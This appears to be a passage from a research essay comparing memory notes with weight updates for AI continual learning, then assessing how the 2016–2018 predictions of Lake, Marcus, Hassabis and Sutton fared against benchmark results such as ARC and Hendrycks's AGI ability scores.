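Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with the full record in its input. It gained 18.2% with a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full record, 20.2% with a retrieval system, and only 8.6% with a "playbook" of lessons that cost over three times as much to run. Asawa's team therefore slightly overstated the result in concluding that dedicated memory systems do worse than keeping everything. Each task also had only tens of problems, so the full record was still manageable, but it wouldn't be after months in a job.

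Notes can do harm when a model draws the wrong lesson. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an agent added a rule to its own instructions to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. A full record would have kept the evidence against that rule.

Notes also go out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes tasks in which agents rarely succeeded without experience from an earlier task. That experience helped much less when a tool had changed in the meantime, whether the agents kept it as a conversation, a memory file, retrieved entries or a reusable program. But agents with notes checked the documentation in 24% to 34% of runs, compared with 2% for those relying on the old conversation.

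AI agents can forget even when their weights don't change. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* found that agents could fail at tasks they had solved before just because developers had given them more tools, instructions or specialist helpers to choose from.

A person starting a job also relies on notes at first but gradually stops needing them. The work becomes faster and takes less thought, and part of the skill is hard to write down, such as knowing which customers go quiet when something is wrong. An agent with notes has to reread them every session. It has a record of its earlier work, but that work has not changed it the way practice changes a person. Henry Molaison, a patient who lost much of both hippocampi to surgery in 1953, was in a way the opposite case. Over three days he got better at tracing a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, though he didn't remember having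 done it before.

### Changing the weights during use

Since 2025 researchers have tried several ways of letting a model's weights change after release.

In late 2025 Arnuv Tandon and colleagues applied test-time training, the brief retraining that had helped with ARC puzzles, to long documents. Their model trains itself to predict the text as it reads, which stores a compressed version of the text in some of its weights. With 128,000 tokens of input, it ran 2.7 times faster than a standard model and predicted text about as well. But it was much worse at finding a specific detail in a long text, and the changes to its weights last only for that text.

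Ali Behrouz and others at Google built a model called Hope, in which some memory layers change frequently as text comes in and others change rarely, loosely like the hippocampus and cortex. With 1.3 billion parameters, it averaged 57.2% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 52.3% for a standard model of the same size. Those tests measure general ability, so they reveal little about whether Hope could retain a new skill for weeks.

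Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta measured how much a model forgets when it learns new facts. Their model had a large table of memory slots, only a few of which are active at a time. They changed only the slots that were much more active for the new facts than for ordinary text. The model's score on older general-knowledge questions fell by 11%. Retraining the whole model on the same facts cut that score by 89%, and training a small set of added weights, a popular method that uses fewer computing resources, cut it by 71%.

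In SEAL, from Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT, a model writes its own training data. It reads a passage, writes out what follows from it, and trains on that text. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write text that helps it answer questions about the passage without seeing it. Its accuracy on these questions was 33.5% after training on the passage alone and 47.0% with its own text, slightly higher than with text written by the much larger GPT-4.1. But when SEAL learned one passage after another, it increasingly forgot the earlier ones.

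Updating a program's weights carelessly can be worse than not updating them. *LeMémoire* (2026) tested a program that adjusts its weights during each attempt at a task and normally resets them afterwards. When the program kept the changes for later attempts at PushT, the block-sliding task, its success rate fell by 21 to 59 percentage points. The program did not replay earlier attempts, so the result is evidence only against updating without replay.

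*Sleep-Time Training* (2026) comes closer to the theory of complementary learning systems. While an agent is idle, the method repairs faulty steps from past sessions and uses reinforcement learning to update the agent's weights with the lessons.

### Practice in people and agents

No published test seems to follow people and agents through the same real job for weeks. The closest is Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which gives each player ten playthroughs of an obscure wilderness board game with 21 objectives to discover. The first eight are practice, and the better of the last two counts as the score. Models can keep notes, and their earlier record is condensed into a summary several times in a single playthrough. Epoch recruited 15 people in the summer of 2026 and paid them for up to 60 hours each.

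At first, models hardly improved with practice. Outside auditors found that the models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and didn't correct contradictions. By October, Epoch AI had reported that Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one setting with ten playthroughs than with two, and that other leading models gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially.

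Epoch measures improvement somewhat differently for models and people. It compares a model's score over ten playthroughs with its score in separate runs where it has only two and must do its best immediately. For people, it compares the last two playthroughs with the first two, which didn't count towards their result. This may exaggerate how much people learned, so the gap between models and people may be smaller than it looks.

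Li's team tested people and AI agents on 20 text games with strange hidden rules. In one, players get promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. Players had five or ten attempts at each game.

| | Peak score | Average score | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring person | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Top five people | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
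| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |

In Li and colleagues' test, the leading agents improved slightly more than the top five people and had higher average scores. Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people reached higher peaks than any agent, but they selected those people for their peak scores. So agents with notes can already learn about as much as people do over a handful of attempts. Neither test covers the months people take to become really good at a job.

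### Are notes enough?

The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that AI's lack of continual learning was a major obstacle to replacing human workers. He imagined teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next student, who has never played. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became.

In an interview reported in Sina's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), Hassabis called it wasteful to put everything into a long input. He thought AI might need something like sleep to pick out useful information and add it to existing knowledge without overwriting any of that knowledge.

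Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants agents to learn continuously from their own experience. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. Published results for that method mainly address a different problem, in which networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. The method restores this ability by resetting a few little-used units at a time, which doesn't by itself preserve old skills.

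However, Wang (2026) points out in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* that an agent can get better at its job without a new model, for example by learning which tool to choose. The saxophone comparison also assumes a beginner, whereas a current model already knows how to program, so its notes may need to hold only details specific to one company.

Saving notes can greatly improve an AI system's performance. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), a robot-control agent that saved notes and code raised its success rate on simulated tasks from 26.4% to 84.1%, though the researchers ran the practice five times per task and kept the most successful run. Learning later tasks didn't erase earlier gains. *Learning by Doing* (2026) reports that written skill files raised one small model's pass rate on groups of related app tasks from 50.3% to 72.8%. Keeping a model's reasoning between moves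 accounted for much of GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

It is less clear whether notes help the best models most. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) found that a strong model kept improving as it was given more guidelines from past work. *REM* (2026) found that memories that helped middling coding agents made the strongest ones worse. The two studies used different tasks and memories, so both findings may be right.

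Frequent retraining would teach a model some of what notes leave out. Developers can mix new material with old, which is replay on a very large scale, and give every user the updated model. But a general model released every few months can't learn one company's private habits within days. Training a small set of added weights for each customer could achieve this, if it didn't cause the forgetting that Lin's team measured.

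A direct test would put copies of one model into the same unfamiliar job for several months, alongside people new to it. One copy would keep notes, another would update its weights, a third would do both, and a fourth would start fresh every day. All would regularly face the same unseen tasks, some similar to their recent work and some similar to their first week's work. *AhaBench* (2026) already provides common rules for comparing notes with weight updates, though in shorter exercises.

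The researchers should record time and cost as well as success, because skilled people get faster. If the note-keeping copy stopped improving while the people and the weight-updating copy kept improving, Patel would be right that something important is missing. If the note-keeping copy kept pace with them and its notes didn't keep getting longer and more expensive to read, changing the weights would only be a convenience.

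## Did the gaps close in the way the critics expected?

The three papers of 2016 to 2018 also predicted, with varying confidence, how machines would get the abilities they lacked. Lake and colleagues expected progress from causal models and reusable parts, Marcus from combining neural networks with symbols, and Hassabis from studying the brain. Other researchers disagreed at the time, and some of their predictions were more accurate.

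### Should a machine start with concepts or learn them?

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* appeared in a journal alongside 27 commentaries. Many commentators liked the paper's list of ingredients but disagreed about where a machine should get them.

Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, including Hassabis, gave DeepMind's view in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017). They agreed that humanlike intelligence depends on rich internal models, but they wanted machines to build those models themselves, with minimal help from engineers. Lake's handwriting program, BPL, worked because its designers knew that letters consist of strokes. Designers can also borrow from physics and psychology, which are mature sciences. But nobody has a comparable theory of conversation, Japanese cuisine or ice skating, so a method that needs such a theory has limited use.

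Lake's team had complained that a rival network from DeepMind needed extensive training before it could draw new letters from one example. Botvinick and colleagues replied that BPL also depended on a great deal of earlier experience, in its case that of the people who designed it.

The DeepMind team did accept some general built-in assumptions, though, because these leave the details to learning. Image networks are designed around the assumption that a cat is still a cat if it moves to another part of the picture, and DeepMind's interaction networks around the assumption that the world contains objects that affect each other.

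In *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues doubted that a network needs explicit compositional representations. They granted that the DQN learned unlike a person, because it started every game from scratch. They proposed training networks on many related tasks, so that learning one would speed up the next. They suggested tasks common in human culture, including "follow written instructions" and "incorporate comments from a teacher". This was a good forecast, because since 2022 developers have turned text predictors into useful assistants largely by training them to follow written instructions and to give answers that people rate highly.

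Other commentators thought Lake's team wanted to build in too little. Elizabeth Spelke and Joseph Blass argued that machines should begin with core knowledge. Spelke's experiments with infants had produced much of the evidence for it.

Lake and colleagues replied that the ingredients mattered more than their origin, but they also predicted that genuine intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and compositionality were "unlikely to emerge from gradient-based learning in a relatively generic neural network". Gradient-based learning trains nearly all neural networks by gradually adjusting their connections. They thought that getting these abilities without building anything in might take something more like evolution, with a vast search over different network designs. They preferred to start with a few well-supported concepts, above all that of a physical object, and to work out later how a machine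 might learn them.

Lake's team also had to defend giving language a small place in their list. Michael Henry Tessler and two colleagues argued that people learn quickly partly because other people tell them things. Lake's team agreed that this was important, but thought researchers would be better able to tackle language once they understood the abilities children have before learning language.

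### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, opposed building in concepts of any kind. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he described a pattern:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program.
2. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying.
3. Progress then slows, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way.
4. A more general method overtakes the program by using far more computation.

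The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In the 1970s, several teams competed to build speech recognisers. Some used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but statistical methods that did much more calculation beat them.

Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only general methods of search and learning, because the cost of computation keeps falling. He named space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries among the things to leave out. Most of these belong to the core knowledge that Spelke wanted to build in.

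Sutton's argument has two weaknesses. First, it is about the long run, so whenever a hand-built method is winning, a defender can answer that the long run hasn't arrived yet. Second, as Sutton acknowledged, modern image networks still contain some built-in knowledge, such as the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. The essay is therefore better read as advice to build in less knowledge than researchers are tempted to.

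### What closed the gaps

Most of the progress began with training general networks on a great deal of text. The transformer has no built-in concept of an object, a cause or another mind, but large transformers trained to predict text learned to use newly defined words, follow instructions and write programs. Lake's team had expected researchers to make progress on language after they understood intuitive physics. Roughly the opposite happened, since models that write fluently still lose track of a ball hidden under one of three cups.

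Larger networks were not enough on their own. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue against the hypothesis that "scaling is all you need". The history of ARC supports them, because the big gains came from longer reasoning and from reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions can be checked.

But learning and search are the two methods Sutton recommended, so his prediction has matched the way reasoning improved more closely than those of Lake, Marcus or Hassabis. Language models do, however, get much of their knowledge from human writing, and for this reason Sutton was reluctant to count them as a clear case of the bitter lesson in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Still, nobody wrote that knowledge into the models as rules about objects or grammar, which is what his essay had warned against.

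Lake helped to test his own prediction about compositionality. In 2023, he and Baroni trained a transformer and showed that a fairly generic network can acquire compositionality through gradient-based learning, at least in miniature languages. However, they designed the practice languages to produce this ability.

Intuitive physics fits the 2017 prediction better, because Meta's video models gained only patchy knowledge of it from footage. But general language models, which have no built-in concept of objects, now lead on IntPhys 2, and nobody has yet used such a concept to close the remaining gap to people.

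Lake was better at predicting what a capable machine would do than how it would learn to do it. Like EMPA, the game-playing program that followed his team's approach, GPT-6 Astra explores a new game, works out its rules and uses them to plan. But EMPA's designers gave it the language for writing those rules, while Astra seems to have learned how to describe games from training.

### Is a network that uses code a hybrid?

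Marcus has claimed more credit for how things turned out than Lake or Hassabis have. In spring 2026, some of the source code leaked for Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets its Claude models write and run programs. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to one file of 3,167 lines, with 486 branching points nested up to 12 levels deep. He called it classical symbolic AI and concluded that Anthropic had adopted the combination of neural networks and symbols that he had recommended for 25 years. He also cites other examples, such as DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, and adds that any model that runs code uses symbolic AI for part of the work.

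The leaked file is weak evidence because it shows that conventional software surrounds the model but not which of the two does the difficult reasoning. Almost every computer program contains if-then statements. The DQN also needed ordinary code to store its experiences and sample from them, and Marcus still used it as an example of deep learning's limits.

AlphaGeometry is a better example. A neural network suggests an extra point or line to add to a diagram, and a separate program with built-in rules of geometry works out what follows. Combining two parts that each do something the other does badly is close to what Marcus proposed in 2018.

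The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge, a mathematician, guided the AI for months. The work also relied on Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Lean. Neither a person nor a language model alone could reliably check the 250,000-page proof, so symbolic software such as Lean was essential to the result.

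Alpöge and Claude, not the proof checker, had to come up with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude could write in Lean's strict language because it had learned to. Marcus's original case for hybrids was that networks can't reliably apply a rule outside the range of their training examples, so engineers have to add a part that can. A network that writes long, correct formal proofs has learned to handle rules and variables far better than his 1997 networks did. It still makes mistakes and needs the checker to catch them, much as people need pencil and paper for long division. The proof therefore supports Marcus's engineering advice more than it supports his account of what networks can't learn.

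Marcus compares the achievement to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which used brute force and didn't generalise to much else. The comparison seems too harsh, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and translate languages. His point about the resources is stronger, since no field outside mathematics has anything like mathlib.

### A small program improves a neural network

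A more direct test is to add a symbolic program to a neural one and measure the difference. Case and Danger did this with AlexNot, their program that searches for short rules without a neural network. They combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 ARC competition, and the pair scored 31.53% on the competition's ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

The gain over NVARC was probably closer to four points than seven. NVARC scored 27.64% on the public leaderboard in 2025. Its winning score of 24.03%, which suggests a gain of over seven points, came from the fully private puzzles. The smaller gain is still impressive for a program that processes all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes on the competition's hardware. ARC also allows two answers per puzzle, which makes it easier to improve the score by combining two solvers with different weaknesses.

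In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a similar result in robotics. Researchers at Tufts University tested robot-control systems on a version of the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. A hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks, compared with 34% for the better of two neural models. The hybrid also solved 78% of trials with four blocks, which it had not practised, while both neural models failed every four-block trial.

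These experiments are good evidence that symbolic parts help small neural systems. They are weaker evidence about large ones, which have since scored far higher on ARC-AGI-2. The 2026 entry that scored 87.22% used symbols heavily, but they were short programs that the network wrote.

Some entries mix the approaches more mildly. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that briefly retrains on each puzzle, produces about 180 possible answers and ranks them by symmetry, on the assumption that an answer is more likely to be right if it stays plausible when the puzzle is, say, rotated. The DeepMind commentators accepted general assumptions of this sort, but symmetry is on Sutton's list of things to leave out.

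### The rules GPT-6 Astra wrote

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, when playing unfamiliar games, recorded how each game worked as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. In one game, a note that began "L8: hub q2" recorded the level, the direction of a central hub and the lengths of several moving parts. Models from earlier in the year had mostly failed to get this far. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. A common error was to identify an action's local effect correctly but misunderstand how the whole game worked.

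In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" to see an OpenAI product create and use symbolic models of the world. He added that the key question was how robust this ability was, and that outsiders knew little about how the system worked.

That second point also limits Marcus's own claim. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to behave as intended), and its launch page describes no separate symbolic component. If there isn't one, then a neural network learned to write and follow explicit rules, as Hansen and colleagues hoped. Marcus would still have been right that explicit rules are useful for this kind of task, but wrong that engineers had to add a separate component to handle them.

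Astra's much higher score when it could keep its reasoning between moves suggests that it uses what it writes. Apparently no one has published an experiment that alters the rules in Astra's notes and measures how its play changes. If Astra made the moves that false rules recommend, that would clearly show that its notes guide its play. The researchers who built Agima ran a similar test by replacing its imagined pictures with grey ones.

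The word "hybrid" therefore covers systems that differ in who supplied the symbols:

| System | Symbolic part | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Rules of Go and a search through possible moves | Programmers |
| AlexNot with NVARC | A search for short rules | Programmers |
| Claude on the Riemann hypothesis | Lean and mathlib | Programmers and mathematicians; Claude learned to use them |
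| 87.22% entry on ARC-AGI-2 | A short program for each puzzle | The network, using an ordinary programming language |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Rules and shorthand for each game | Apparently the network |

People supply most of the symbolic part in the top rows and much less in the bottom ones. If "hybrid" covers all five, Marcus's prediction is correct but no longer conflicts with Sutton's or DeepMind's. If it covers only systems whose designers added the symbolic reasoning, the best results of 2026 mostly came from other systems.

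### How much came from neuroscience?

Hassabis and colleagues defined neuroscience so broadly that their prediction is hard to prove wrong. Reinforcement learning grew partly out of research on how animals learn, but engineers were already using it, along with experience replay, by 2017.

The main advances since then have drawn less on brain research. Google researchers developed the transformer for translation and judged it by how well it translated, although its "attention" mechanism takes its name from psychology. Developers then found that larger transformers trained on more text could do more. Written reasoning came from experiments with language models. Brain research helped inspire programs that plan in imagination, as hoped in the 2017 paper, but language models mostly plan in words.

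Neuroscience may contribute more to continual learning. Researchers working on it still borrow from the theory of complementary learning systems, and nobody has found an engineering solution that makes the theory unnecessary.

### What the three say is missing now

Lake has changed his view of neural networks the most. *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, which he published with Kazuki Irie in 2025, reviews four long-standing complaints about networks: they forget old tasks, need too many examples, struggle with reasoning in several steps and don't generalise systematically. Irie and Lake argued that researchers can make progress on all four by giving a network an incentive to improve at each missing skill and plenty of practice at it. They thought this also helped to explain why large language models do better than earlier networks,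 because the varied text used to train language models contains some of the right practice.

This differs greatly from the 2017 statement about what was unlikely to emerge, but it isn't a complete reversal. Lake had always allowed that a machine might learn the ingredients, and he still thinks that ordinary training on something else is an unreliable way to get them. Irie and Lake see an important open question in whether a child's surroundings provide practice comparable to the 100,000 artificial languages a researcher can give a network.

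Hassabis now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, quite soon, possibly in 2028 or 2029. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that he shortened his forecast to these dates in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*, though several technical limits remain. He, Shane Legg and James Manyika introduced Google's new DeepMind Institute with the words "As we near AGI".

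The gaps he emphasises have changed since 2017. By June 2026, according to Sina, he was stressing lasting memory and saying that AI's next step was to start asking questions rather than answer more complicated ones. He has proposed training a system only on material from 1911 or earlier to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. His emphasis on creativity has been consistent, since the 2017 paper already called it perhaps the hardest challenge.

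Marcus's view of the remedy has changed least. He says the hybrid approach was only the first of four parts of a programme he published in 2020, and that AI still needs better knowledge, reasoning and models of the world. He has become more generous about particular systems, calling Astra impressive and the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but he doubts that either will carry over to tasks whose results can't be reliably checked. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that OpenAI's mathematical results in October might be a real step towards AGI or might only be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data. OpenAI had not published enough about its method for outsiders to know which.

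He has at least committed to some tests. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about ten tasks that AI might accomplish by the end of 2027. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them. One task is to translate arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI may soon manage that one, given the formal proofs it produced that autumn.

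### Two maps of human abilities

The critics chose gaps from the research they knew best. Two teams have since tried to list human abilities more systematically, so that the weaknesses found in a machine don't depend on who is looking.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) started from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed over decades of ability testing. They divided intelligence into ten abilities worth 10 points each and used a well-educated adult as the standard.

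| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The profile is more informative than the total. Equal weights are only a convenient choice, and a system could in theory score 90 and be unable to remember anything from the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this and compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits the whole engine.

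The zero for long-term memory also depends on what counts as memory. Hendrycks's team regards very long inputs and searchable stores as workarounds for a missing ability. Someone who counts notes as memory would give current agents some credit. ARC's organisers and OpenAI disagreed in much the same way about harnesses.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026) also lists ten abilities: perception, generation (producing things such as speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition is knowing how well you know something, and executive functions include planning and resisting a tempting but wrong response. The framework doesn't include scores. Its designers propose giving the same new tasks to AI systems and a representative sample of adults, then reporting where each system falls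 within the range of human results. They also offered prizes for new tests of the five abilities that existing tests measured worst: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

DeepMind's human standard is better because it compares AI with a range of real human results, which avoids having to decide what a "well-educated adult" can do. The advantage of Hendrycks and colleagues' map is that they have used it, so other people can dispute particular scores. Neither map has a heading for intuitive physics or imagination, two of the most prominent abilities in Hassabis's 2017 paper, so a good overall result on either could still hide those gaps. GPT-5 is well over a year old, and later models would almost certainly score higher on reasoning.

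### Answers that a program can check

None of the papers from 2016 to 2018 sorted abilities by whether a computer can check the answers. That distinction now seems to predict AI's progress better than most of the headings they used. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking would help more in mathematics than elsewhere.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) make a broader version of the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. The way developers train reasoning models would explain such a chasm. A program can mark a million attempts at a mathematics problem overnight, but people have to judge whether a research plan is good, and they often disagree.

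Good evidence supports the difference in level. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, but it did none of Epoch AI's office tasks well enough for Epoch to accept the work.

It is harder to show that the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is growing, because that requires comparable measurements of both over time. A pass mark can hide improvement, since work that rises from terrible to nearly acceptable fails both times. Scores on checkable tests stop rising once a model gets nearly everything right. Human help also makes the comparison harder. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still set the agenda for the mathematical and scientific results of November 2026, supplied the initial strategies and interpreted the output. Those are open-ended tasks that nobody knows how to check automatically,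 so even these celebrated successes on checkable problems relied on people for the open-ended parts.
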